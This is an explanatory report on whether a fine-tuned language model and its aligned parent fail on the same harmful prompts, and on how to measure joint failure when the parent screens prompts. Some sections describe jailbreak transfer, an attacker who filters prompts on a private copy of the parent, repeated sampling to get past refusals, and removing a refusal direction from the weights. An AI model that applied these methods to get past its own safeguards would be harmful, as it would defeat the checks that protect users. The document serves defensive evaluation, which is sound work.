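# Do a base model and its fine-tuned descendant fail on the same harmful prompts?

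## What does it mean to screen a fine-tuned model with its parent?

A company that wants a customer service chatbot usually downloads an open language model, such as a chat model from Meta's Llama series, and trains it further on its own transcripts and product manuals. That further training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. One cheap precaution is to send every customer message to the original model first and pass only the messages it does not reject to the company's version. In this arrangement, called a parent screen, the original model is the parent and the company's version is the derivative. The screen protects the company only to the extent that the parent rejects harmful messages that the derivative would answer.

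Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, call fine-tuning released models the dominant way to build language-model products, and list customer service, document processing and code generation among the uses of Llama 3. A single released model can have a large and growing number of derivatives made by unrelated organisations.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine which fragment of text it produces next. Developers first set them by pretraining the model to predict the next fragment across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Models meant for the public then go through post-training, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes as teaching them to follow instructions and to refuse requests that break the developer's safety policies, such as requests for help with violence. The part that teaches refusal is refusal training, and researchers call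 the resulting model "aligned".

Fine-tuning continues a parent model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the existing weights and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. At rank 16, its correction is the product of two thin matrices that together hold about 131,000. LoRA therefore leaves the parent's weights intact, and an engineer who has kept the correction separate can switch it off to run the parent alone.

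A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request reworded or extended so that a model trained to refuse it complies. People write some of these by hand, often as role-play. Others come from an automatic search for a string of characters that makes the model open its reply with words like "Sure, here is".

### Two meanings of "base model"

Much confusion in this literature comes from two uses of the phrase "base model". Some researchers mean a raw pretrained model, with no instruction or refusal training. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, use it this way for Foundation-Sec-8B, which their team at Cisco made by continuing the pretraining of the raw Llama 3.1-8B on cybersecurity text. Others mean whatever model the fine-tuning started from, which is usually an aligned chat model. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026),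 in *HyperSafe*, use "safety-aligned base LLM" for the chat versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Tan and colleagues call an aligned model "pretrained". Most experiments relevant to screening with a parent use an aligned parent.

The difference matters because a raw model screens prompts unreliably. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three raw models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, while their chat versions refused 90%. Some of the raw models' refusals probably come from chatbot transcripts that had leaked into the pretraining text, though one of the three models predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a standard raw model completed unsafe prompts 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model whose pretraining included safety measures.

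Small changes can shift the average a lot, which is more troubling than the average itself. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave 200 unsafe prompts to the raw Olmo-3-7B, eight times each. It refused 56.3% of the time and gave a harmful response 27.3% of the time. They then wrote the opening of the reply themselves. When the reply began with a space and "Okay," the model refused 38.3% of the time. When a full stop and a blank line replaced the space, it refused 81.9% of the time, and harmful responses fell from 42.4% to 0.2%. On two raw Qwen3 models, the blank-line opening lowered refusal instead. A company could not rely on a raw model to screen prompts when such a small change in formatting affects its refusals so much. From here on, "parent" means an aligned parent unless the text says otherwise.

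Not every fine-tuned model has an aligned parent. Cisco's team trained a chat model from Foundation-Sec-8B, which is itself a raw model built on Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The chat model's nearest aligned relative is Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1-8B. Cisco's chat model did clearly better than Meta's on the malicious prompts of HarmBench, a public test set, so anyone who used Meta's model to screen Cisco's would be relying on the one that is worse at refusing.

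### Three ways to run the screen

Every method of screening a fine-tuned model with its parent has the same basic structure, which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write as two functions in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. The function *g* inspects the prompt *x* and returns a verdict, and *f* is the deployed model. If *g*(*x*) is "safe", the user receives *f*(*x*). Otherwise, the user receives a fixed refusal. The methods differ in how the parent supplies *g*.

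The simplest way is to have the parent answer the prompt first, as the customer typed it. A small program or another model then decides whether the reply is a refusal. If it is, the system blocks the prompt; otherwise, it discards the reply and passes the prompt to the fine-tuned model. *SafeDream* (2026) uses this procedure to detect multi-turn attacks with safety-trained chat models. After each turn, it feeds the conversation so far to the model, and a classifier checks whether the response is a refusal.

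Refusal is a noisy signal, however. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four chat models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings, varying the random seed and the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different decisions (refuse, partly comply, comply) under different settings. At temperature zero the figure was 5% to 12%, partly because the model judging the responses made errors. An engineer would therefore run the parent at temperature zero, which removes much of the variation but not all of it.

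A second option is to ask the parent whether a prompt requests something harmful. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *SelfDefend*. It sends the user's prompt to two instances of a language model at once. One starts to write an answer, while the other receives the prompt wrapped in an instruction to pick out any harmful part of it or, in a variant, the intention behind it. The system holds the answer back until the checking instance has replied, but this need cause little delay because the two run at the same time and the reply to a normal prompt is usually just "No". Earlier, in *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and Hull (2023) had a second instance judge the finished response instead of the prompt.

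Asking a model whether a prompt is harmful can give a different result from checking whether it refuses the prompt, even with the same weights. With GPT-3.5 both screening prompts and answering them, SelfDefend cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks by about 66% on average, to 0.236, so GPT-3.5 flagged many prompts it would have answered. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) points to a likely reason in earlier research: a model's internal state can still encode that a request is harmful while the model produces a harmful reply. Recognition and refusal are partly separate, and fine-tuning or a jailbreak may damage one without damaging the other.

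The remaining option is to train the parent to screen. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the widely used open guards have between 2 and 27 billion weights, and their makers trained them to write out a verdict, using roughly 10,000 to 87,000 examples. The games company Roblox built its own guard by applying low-rank fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with more than 384,000 policy instructions, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025).

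A guard of this kind is another derivative of the parent, like the customer-service model, and training has changed its judgement as well as its output format. Guards can also come from a different family than the model they screen, as when WildGuard screens a Llama derivative. *ReasoningShield* (2025) traces WildGuard to a Mistral model, the first Llama Guard to Llama 2, and Llama Guard 4 to a cut-down Llama 4 Scout.

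### Four outcomes for a harmful prompt

Whichever way the parent gives its verdict, a harmful prompt can end in one of four places.

| | Derivative refuses | Derivative answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent blocks** | Both hold. The screen changes nothing. | Acquired failure. The screen prevents a harmful answer. |
| **Parent lets through** | A miss by the screen, but the derivative holds. | Inherited failure. The harmful answer reaches the user. |

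The screen is useful only for prompts in the upper right cell. Aliev and colleagues define their problem the same way, as fine-tuning that leads a model to comply with harmful prompts its aligned starting point would refuse. This report calls such a prompt an acquired failure, because the derivative picked it up in training. The lower right cell holds the inherited failures, which get past both models, so checking with the parent cannot remove them.

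The left column is easy to overlook when judging a screen. A parent might block 90% of harmful prompts and still add nothing, if the derivative already refuses all of those and answers only the other 10%. Blocking just half of the prompts could help a great deal if that half includes the ones the derivative answers.

Cisco's report shows how much screening can help, although it used a guard model, Llama Guard, rather than a parent model. On 400 HarmBench prompts, the chat model alone refused or answered safely 92% of the time, leaving about 32 failures. With Llama Guard added, the system rejected 99%, leaving about four. The guard therefore caught about 28 of the 32 failures, and its verdicts on the other 368 prompts did not affect safety.

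Refusals vary from one sample to the next, so a borderline request has some probability of falling in each cell. A user who can send the same message ten times has ten chances of landing in the lower-right cell.

### When fine-tuning adds an ability

The table doesn't show a problem that arises when fine-tuning gives the derivative knowledge the parent lacks. The parent may treat a prompt that draws on this knowledge as harmless, or it may fail to refuse simply because it has no dangerous information to give.

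*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance: "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". A haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding one can mislead whoever relies on the valuation. A general-purpose guard may well not connect the word with finance. The same problem could arise between a general parent and a derivative trained on a bank's documents. The parent would let the prompt through, and its own answer might be about hairdressing, but the derivative would produce a usable method.

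The parent failed as a gatekeeper because it let the prompt through, although its own reply would have done no harm if it had been the deployed model. The prompt belongs in the lower right cell with the inherited failures, even though the derivative did not inherit this one, because the user's safety depends on whether a prompt gets past both models. Aliev and colleagues raise a similar worry that general safety filters may miss harmful responses triggered by "newly learned task-specific syntax or domain patterns". They offer this as a motive for their own method and do not measure how often it happens.

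How common such cases are probably depends on how much the derivative learned. Cisco's team taught its model about security through continued pretraining on a large corpus, and avoided adding new knowledge in post-training because earlier work had linked that practice to made-up answers. A model trained this way can do many things its ancestors couldn't. A customer-service model trained on a few thousand polite transcripts gains much less ability, unless the company also connects it to tools. If it can issue refunds, it could do harm by complying with a request to send a stranger's refund to a new card, while its parent would have no way to carry out the request.

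### The attraction and the doubt

Teams like using the parent as a screen for practical reasons. The company has already downloaded it, and its developer and many outsiders have already tested it. It also hasn't been trained on the company's data, which matters because damage from fine-tuning is hard to see and hard to undo. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) notes that a fine-tuned model can still seem useful for its task after its safety has degraded, and that the provider may not know which training examples did the harm. With a screen, the team doesn't have to repair the model. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for the popularity of separate guards, which work without any change to the deployed model's weights.

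Screening a fine-tuned model with its parent has drawbacks besides the extra computing. The parent also refuses some harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the rate of such refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 models, with almost no correlation between a model's refusal of harmless prompts and its compliance with harmful ones. Some companies fine-tune partly to get rid of these refusals. Cisco's team complains that the strict guardrails of commercial models limit their use in security work, and a parent screen would restore the parent's guardrails. Huang and colleagues describe the conflict more generally, with a cautious checker rejecting requests that, for example, a creative-writing assistant's own policy allows.

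The serious doubt is about the lower right cell. Parent and derivative share nearly all their history and, after low-rank fine-tuning, nearly all their weights, so they may also share blind spots. Evidence from jailbreak prompts supports this. In Tan and colleagues' tests, these prompts transferred best from a parent to its own derivatives. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that they transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations.

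That evidence comes from prompts built to defeat a model. A customer who types a plainly harmful question has not chosen the wording with the parent in mind, but an attacker can do so. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who has never sent a message to the company's chatbot but knows which open model it came from. The attacker can download that parent, try wordings in private until one works, and then send that one to the chatbot. If the company screens prompts with the same parent, run in the same way, the attacker has already tested the wording against the screen.

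## How can one measure whether two models fail together?

A team can work out how much a parent screen protects users by measuring three rates on the same set of harmful prompts. The screen's miss rate, *p*₁, is the share of prompts that the parent lets through. The derivative's rate of harmful answers, *p*₂, is the share it answers without the screen. The joint failure rate, *J*, is the share that the parent lets through and the derivative answers, shown in the lower right cell of the table above. The screen reduces the share of prompts that get harmful answers from *p*₂ to *J*.

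*J* has to be measured because it equals *p*₁ times *p*₂ only if the two models fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion, but that figure is too low if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested for independence in two Claude models that judged whether an AI agent's proposed action was dangerous. Each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%.

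### The formula and its limits

Give each model a score of 1 on a prompt where it fails and 0 where it holds. The average scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the average of their product is *J*, because the product is 1 only when both fail. The covariance of the two scores is therefore *J* − *p*₁*p*₂. A score that is always 0 or 1, with average *p*, has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation *r*, and rearranging gives

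*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This holds exactly for any two models that face the same prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies it to stacks of safeguards, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to pairs of models that accept the same false claim.

The two failure rates also limit *J* directly. It cannot exceed the smaller of them, because a joint failure has to get past both models. If they add up to more than 100%, some prompts must get past both, so *J* is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1:

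max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

At the upper limit the failures overlap completely: the model that fails less often never fails alone.

The coincident-failure ratio, *J*/(*p*₁*p*₂), divides the rate at which two models fail together, *J*, by the rate expected if their individual failures, with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, were independent. Ghanem (2026) proposes it in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* for a model that writes software and another that checks it. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means the models tend to fail together. For a parent screen, the ratio is the parent's miss rate on the harmful prompts the derivative answers, divided by the parent's miss rate on all the harmful prompts. For Yang's two judges, the ratio is about 4.7.

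### Ordinary harmful prompts

Suppose a team sends 1,000 plainly worded harmful prompts to both models. The parent answers 5% of them, and the derivative, whose refusals were weakened by fine-tuning, answers 40%. With these invented rates, the number of prompts that both models answer could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

| | Independent failures | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Parent blocks, derivative refuses | 570 | 600 |
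| Parent blocks, derivative would answer | 380 | 350 |
| Parent lets through, derivative refuses | 30 | 0 |
| Parent lets through, derivative answers | 20 | 50 |
| Joint failure rate | 2% | 5% |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 1 | 2.5 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.28 |

Without a screen, users would get 400 harmful answers. With it, they get 20 if the two models' failures are independent and 50 if the derivative fails on every prompt the parent fails on. Even in the second case, the screen removes seven in eight harmful answers. A team confident in the 5% figure therefore doesn't need to know much about the correlation to decide whether the screen is worth having.

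Correlation is a poor guide here. The parent fails on 5% of prompts and the derivative on 40%, including every prompt the parent fails on, yet their correlation is only *r* = 0.28. A reader who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the two models fail on mostly different prompts. The correlation between two pass/fail scores can reach 1 only if both models fail equally often, and here the derivative fails on 350 prompts that the parent handles safely, which lowers it. If *p*₁ is the smaller failure rate and *p*₂ the larger, the highest possible correlation is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))), which is 0.28 for 5% and 40%.

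Yang's two judges had equal miss rates, so their correlation could have reached 1. It was about 0.43, which is higher than 0.28 but less than halfway from independence to complete overlap. Yang, like Gorbett and colleagues, therefore divides the correlation by its highest possible value. The result is 0 for independence and 1 for complete overlap, whatever the failure rates.

### Prompts chosen to get past the parent

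Now suppose the 1,000 prompts come from people trying to get around the screen. The parent misses 70% of them, and the derivative answers 75%. With no screen, there would be 750 harmful answers. If the two models failed independently, 525 would remain. If their failures overlapped completely, 700 would remain, so the screen would remove 50 of the 750. Even if their failures overlapped as little as these rates allow, 450 would get through.

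At complete overlap, the coincident-failure ratio is only 1.33 in this case, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary prompts, even though the screen helps far less here. The ratio's maximum is lower when both models fail often. The correlation instead rises, from 0.28 for the ordinary prompts to 0.88 here. Neither number measures how many harmful answers the screen prevents, so a team should always report *p*₂ and *J* alongside them.

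The parent is the same in both cases, and its miss rate rose from 5% to 70% because someone chose the prompts. The 1,000 ordinary prompts show how large this selection effect can be. An attacker can test them on a private copy of the parent, discard the 950 it blocks, and send the chatbot only the 50 it misses. If the chatbot's screen is identical to the parent, all 50 will pass.

The attacker's success then depends on the overlap. If the failures are independent, the derivative answers 20 of the 50 prompts, or 40%, the same success rate the attacker would have had with no screen. If the overlap is complete, it answers all 50, and the attacker does better than with random prompts and no screen, because the private copy of the parent has identified the prompts that work. Someone who sends the same prompts without first sorting them succeeds 2% to 5% of the time.

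The coincident-failure ratio does not reveal this. On the 50 selected prompts *p*₁ is 100%, so *J* equals *p*₂ and the ratio is exactly 1, the value for independence. The correlation is undefined because a score that never varies has a standard deviation of zero. A miss rate of 70% rather than 100% would fit an attacker whose copy of the parent differs somewhat from the company's screen, perhaps in its system prompt (the instructions placed before each conversation).

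For the same reason, a good result on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of how a pair would perform against attackers. No one in Yang's measurements adapted their actions to the judges, and Yang warns against relying on even a nearly independent pair to stop an attack aimed at the cases both judges miss.

### A test a team could run

The team has to decide what counts as a failure before running anything. Yang's judges could refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. Counting referrals as misses instead of catches raised one judge's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8% and reversed five of the study's conclusions. A parent model's replies can also be hard to classify, such as one that begins with a warning and then gives half the answer. The team should use whatever rule the deployed screen will apply.

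The team then sends every prompt to both models, using the deployment settings, and fills in the four cells. Logs from a live system can't replace this step because the derivative never receives the prompts that the parent blocks. Without the derivative's answers to those prompts, the team can't calculate *p*₂ or the number of harmful answers prevented.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found another reason to record how a model responds without safeguards. They tested safeguards around the chat model Vicuna-7B on 800 adversarial prompts. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the prompts and passed on whatever Vicuna answered. The two therefore had a correlation of 1.0, which could be mistaken for a completely shared weakness.

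Both models need to receive the same prompt, word for word. If a tester gets past the parent with one wording and the derivative with another, both models have failed on the same harmful request, but there may be no single message that gets past both. The formula for *J* applies only to messages sent to both models.

Testers should keep ordinary harmful requests in plain wording separate from harmful prompts that someone with access to the parent has selected or reworded. An average over both would depend on their proportions and describe neither kind of user. With the selected or reworded prompts, testers should also attack the screen and the derivative as one system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six. An attack on the assembled stack succeeded for 57%, so the separate tests had overstated the stack's safety.

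A third set contains harmless prompts. The evaluator counts how many of these the parent blocks that the derivative would have answered, since those are the refusals the screen adds. JailbreakBench, a public test set, is a convenient start because it has 100 harmful prompts and a matched set of harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack of seven safeguards let only about 2% of attacks through, but it refused 83% of the matched harmless prompts, compared with 8% for Vicuna alone. The prompts that each safeguard refused on its own added up to only 60%. The rest came from interactions between safeguards, some of which change the prompt or the instructions. A parent screen that only blocks or passes a message shouldn't cause such interactions, so its false alarms can be counted from the four cells.

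Ghanem also advises testers to report the ratio separately for each type of failure, because two models can be independent on one type and fail together on another. Testers should keep the prompts secret and replace them from time to time, so that nobody can tune an attack or a model to them. They should also repeat the test after every fine-tune, which for a parent screen means whenever the derivative changes, even if the parent doesn't. If the parent runs on someone else's servers, the team should log which version produced each response. In Yang's study, the service used a different version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches.

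### How many prompts are enough?

Joint failures are rare on ordinary prompts, so a small test gives only a rough estimate of how often they happen. The confidence intervals below use the Clopper–Pearson method, which suits small counts because it uses exact binomial probabilities. The method requires prompts drawn independently from the kind of traffic the team cares about.

| Prompts tested | Joint failures found | Measured *J* | 95% interval for *J* |
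|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

A joint failure rate of 2% is clearly different from one of 5% when measured on 1,000 prompts, but not on 100. Even if no joint failures appear in 100 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

Overlap is harder still to measure, because it depends on the prompts that the parent misses, and in the ordinary case a test of 100 prompts has only about five of those. If the derivative answers two of the five, its true rate on such prompts could be from 5% to 85%, and the coincident-failure ratio from about 0.1 to 2.1. With 1,000 prompts and 20 answers to 50 misses, the range for the ratio narrows to about 0.7 to 1.4. Both ranges treat the derivative's overall failure rate of 40% as known. A team that splits its 1,000 prompts into ten types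 of harm, as Ghanem's advice implies, again has only about five misses for each type.

A team can test the derivative on fewer prompts by first running a very large pool through the parent. The team then gives the derivative every prompt the parent failed to block, plus a random sample of those it blocked. The parent's misses show how far the failures overlap, and the sample is enough to estimate *p*₂ once the team weights it by the number of blocked prompts it represents.

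A thousand attack prompts that wrap different requests in the same role-play story may succeed or fail largely together, in which case they provide much less information than a thousand unrelated prompts. Attacks also add randomness. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one automated attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards, using the same 100 requests, and the correlation between pairs of runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards they tested had a correlation clearly above that range. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so a high correlation between a parent and its derivative does not by itself prove that shared ancestry caused it.

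### Errors in grading

When the derivative gives thousands of replies, another language model, called a judge, usually decides which are harmful. The judge's mistakes affect only the measurement. But if the component that decides whether the parent has refused mistakes a refusal for an answer, the deployed system will make the same mistake, so the error counts as a miss and belongs in *p*₁.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best agreed with people 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other, and wrongly flagged 6% and 4% of the replies that people had marked as failed attacks. That sounds accurate, but false alarms can swamp a low failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction. If the judge flags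 a share *s* of the truly harmful replies and passes a share *c* of the harmless ones, then

true rate = (measured rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

If a derivative truly answers 40% of harmful prompts, a judge with *s* = 90% and *c* = 94% will report 39.6%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. If a derivative truly answers only 1%, the same judge will report almost 7%. The team has to estimate *s* and *c* from human-labelled replies, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate.

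The labels used to calibrate a judge should be for answers from the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges grading two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where 0 is no better than guessing. In this comparison, a correction that treated both models alike could rank the worse one higher with high confidence. A fine-tuned model often writes differently from its parent, so a team comparing their rates of harmful answers should calibrate the judge separately on each model's answers.

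Replies to jailbreak attacks are probably the hardest to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels, mostly on such replies, and found accuracy close to chance. The sample contained only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals, so the result doesn't apply to everything judges grade. But when a judge flags a reply to an attack as harmful, that verdict needs checking. A panel of judges may not help, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

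For ordinary prompts, a person can simply read every reply from the derivative that could be a joint failure. In the worked example, the parent fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, so only the derivative's replies to those 50 need to be read.

### Repeated attempts

All these counts assume that each model has one fixed response to each prompt. Larsen estimates that a single test run puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category, and recommends at least three runs per prompt. Three runs are reasonable for measuring an average, but a persistent user can try many times and needs only one harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. It found that 6 to 60 times as many requests produced at least one harmful reply as when each request was sampled once.

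How much an attacker gains by repeating a prompt against a parent screen depends on whether the parent gives the same verdict each time. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of passing the parent and an independent 40% chance of getting a harmful answer from the derivative. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that after 100 repetitions of unchanged prompts, every request had received at least one reply with none of the listed refusal phrases. Many such replies may be useless to an attacker, but a screen that recognises refusals by those phrases would let the prompt through.

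If the team instead stores the parent's verdict and reuses it for identical messages, repeating a blocked prompt can't get it through, but repeating a prompt that passed still gives the user more chances at a harmful answer. If the derivative answers such a prompt one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. With enough attempts, *J* rises towards *p*₁, from 2% towards 5% in the ordinary case, and the benefit of independent failures shrinks.

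Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently each time, will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies more than 99% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors inflated the reported success of an attack that tries many variations. A team that tests repeated attempts should have a person confirm at least one harmful reply before counting the prompt as a joint failure.

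## Do prompts that get past the parent also work on the fine-tuned model?

Prompts that get past a parent model often work on its fine-tuned descendants too, but how often depends heavily on the attack. In the most direct measurement so far, between 36% and 89% of the prompts that got past the parent also worked on the fine-tuned model. Prompts that work on both models matter most to a company that uses the parent to screen prompts, because its screening doesn't catch them.

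### Why a derivative might share its parent's weak points

Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the parent's weights frozen and adds a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction at rank 8 is the product of a matrix *B* with 8 columns and a matrix *A* with 8 rows, so the derivative uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* and *A* together hold 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 frozen ones. Tan and colleagues applied rank-8 updates to two matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they trained about 0.06% as many numbers as the model contains.

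Such a derivative may still behave noticeably differently from its parent. The product *BA* is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can alter every entry of *W*. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can take, but not how large the change is in any of them.

Changing one direction in a model's internal state may be enough to affect whether it refuses. The internal state is the long list of numbers that represents a prompt at each layer. Arditi and colleagues identified a "refusal direction", which is the average state on harmful prompts minus the average state on harmless ones. Subtracting it makes a chat model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If *W* is a matrix that writes into the internal state and *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, then *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*) gives the same output as *W*, but with the part along *r* removed.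 This correction has rank 1 and needs only 8,192 numbers. Someone who made this correction to every such matrix would remove the direction completely while training very few numbers.

Training every weight, however, can make little difference compared with training only a few. Tan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with rank-8 fine-tuning, which trains far fewer weights, on the same general-purpose dataset. With their strongest attack, the share of prompts that got past both the parent and the fine-tuned model averaged 75% after full fine-tuning and 77% after rank-8 fine-tuning.

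A better guide is whether fine-tuning leaves the internal representations similar. If a prompt gets past the parent by moving its internal state away from the refusal direction, it should have a similar effect on a derivative that represents prompts in much the same way. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati et al., 2025) tested part of this idea with 10,000 attack strings for each of four chat models. Strings that pushed the state further from the refusal direction worked on more requests, and requests that activated the direction only weakly before a string was added were easier to get answered. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string made for one worked on the other. Most of the analysis covers transfer between requests within one model, so it gives a reason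 to expect that derivatives inherit weaknesses but doesn't measure whether they do.

Tan and colleagues credit Yinghua Zhang and colleagues' *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) with first demonstrating this kind of transfer, in image classifiers. Images altered to fool a pretrained vision model fooled its fine-tuned versions more often than images altered to fool other models did. Ban and Dong's *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) then targeted the early layers of vision networks, which stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. That explanation does not carry over neatly to language models, which don't seem to have such a stable region. Tan's team compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with five derivatives, layer by layer, and could not identify layers that had stayed relatively unchanged. When they adapted Ban and Dong's method to text, it defeated both parent and derivative on only 2% to 11%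 of requests.

Two networks can also share weaknesses without sharing any weights. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers of identical design on the same pictures from different random starting points. Distortions that fooled some of them fooled the others at similar or slightly lower rates. Language models from different companies learn from overlapping web text, so they may share weaknesses too. An experiment on whether a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weaknesses therefore has to compare prompts made on the true parent with prompts made on unrelated models.

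### Eight parents and forty derivatives

Tan and colleagues made that comparison, mainly with eight aligned chat models released in 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. Each run made one pass through the data at a low learning rate. They then ran attacks on each parent using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and sent the resulting prompts to its fine-tuned versions. A judge model graded the replies.

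Fine-tuning had not noticeably damaged the models' refusals. Both parents and derivatives gave harmful answers close to 0% of the time when the harmful requests were worded plainly. The experiment therefore measures the weakness to attacks that parents and derivatives share, separately from the loss of refusals that fine-tuning can cause.

The paper's "transfer success rate" is the share of all prompts tried that draw a harmful reply from both the parent and the derivative, so it is a joint failure rate, *J*. *J* could be low because weaknesses rarely carry over or because the attack rarely worked on the parent. Dividing *J* by the parent's own failure rate separates these possibilities, because it shows how often a prompt that worked on the parent also worked on the derivative. The table gives this result for a standard automated attack and for the strongest attack, which the team designed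 to transfer. The values of *J* are averages over each parent's five derivatives.

| Parent | Standard attack: parent fails | Both fail | Share carried over | Strongest attack: parent fails | Both fail | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 87% | 69.6% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 82% | 62.6% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 96% | 75.8% | 79% |
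| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 100% | 89.0% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 92% | 71.0% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 100% | 86.2% | 86% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 100% | 67.2% | 67% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 99% | 85.6% | 86% |

The shares are approximate because calculating them requires assuming that the same prompts produced the parent's failure rate and the joint rate, and because some are based on few cases. The standard attack defeated Llama-2-13B on only 24 requests, so the share for any one of its derivatives could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The same calculation on two other sets of harmful requests gives broadly similar shares, 30% to 63% for the standard attack and 55% to 93% for the strongest.

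The joint rates alone understate how often the standard attack carries over from the parent to its derivatives. For Llama-2-13B, almost two in five of the prompts that worked on the parent also worked on the derivatives. The joint rate is only 9.4% because it also counts the prompts that failed on the parent, which were three out of four.

When the team ran the standard attack directly on the derivatives, it succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, compared with 24% to 72% on the parents, so fine-tuning left the models about as easy to break as before. But between 44% and 64% of the standard prompts that had worked on a parent failed on its derivatives. The most likely explanation is that these prompts were fitted to the parent's exact weights and only just succeeded there, so a small change to the weights made them fail. The stronger attack probably produced prompts that succeeded by a wider margin.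 It also used other derivatives of the same parent, though never the one under attack, and some real attackers wouldn't have that advantage.

### What the rates mean for a parent screen

If an attacker keeps only the prompts that the parent answers, the "share carried over" is the attacker's success rate against the fine-tuned model. Screening out prompts that the same parent refuses does not lower this rate, because the parent answers all of the attacker's prompts.

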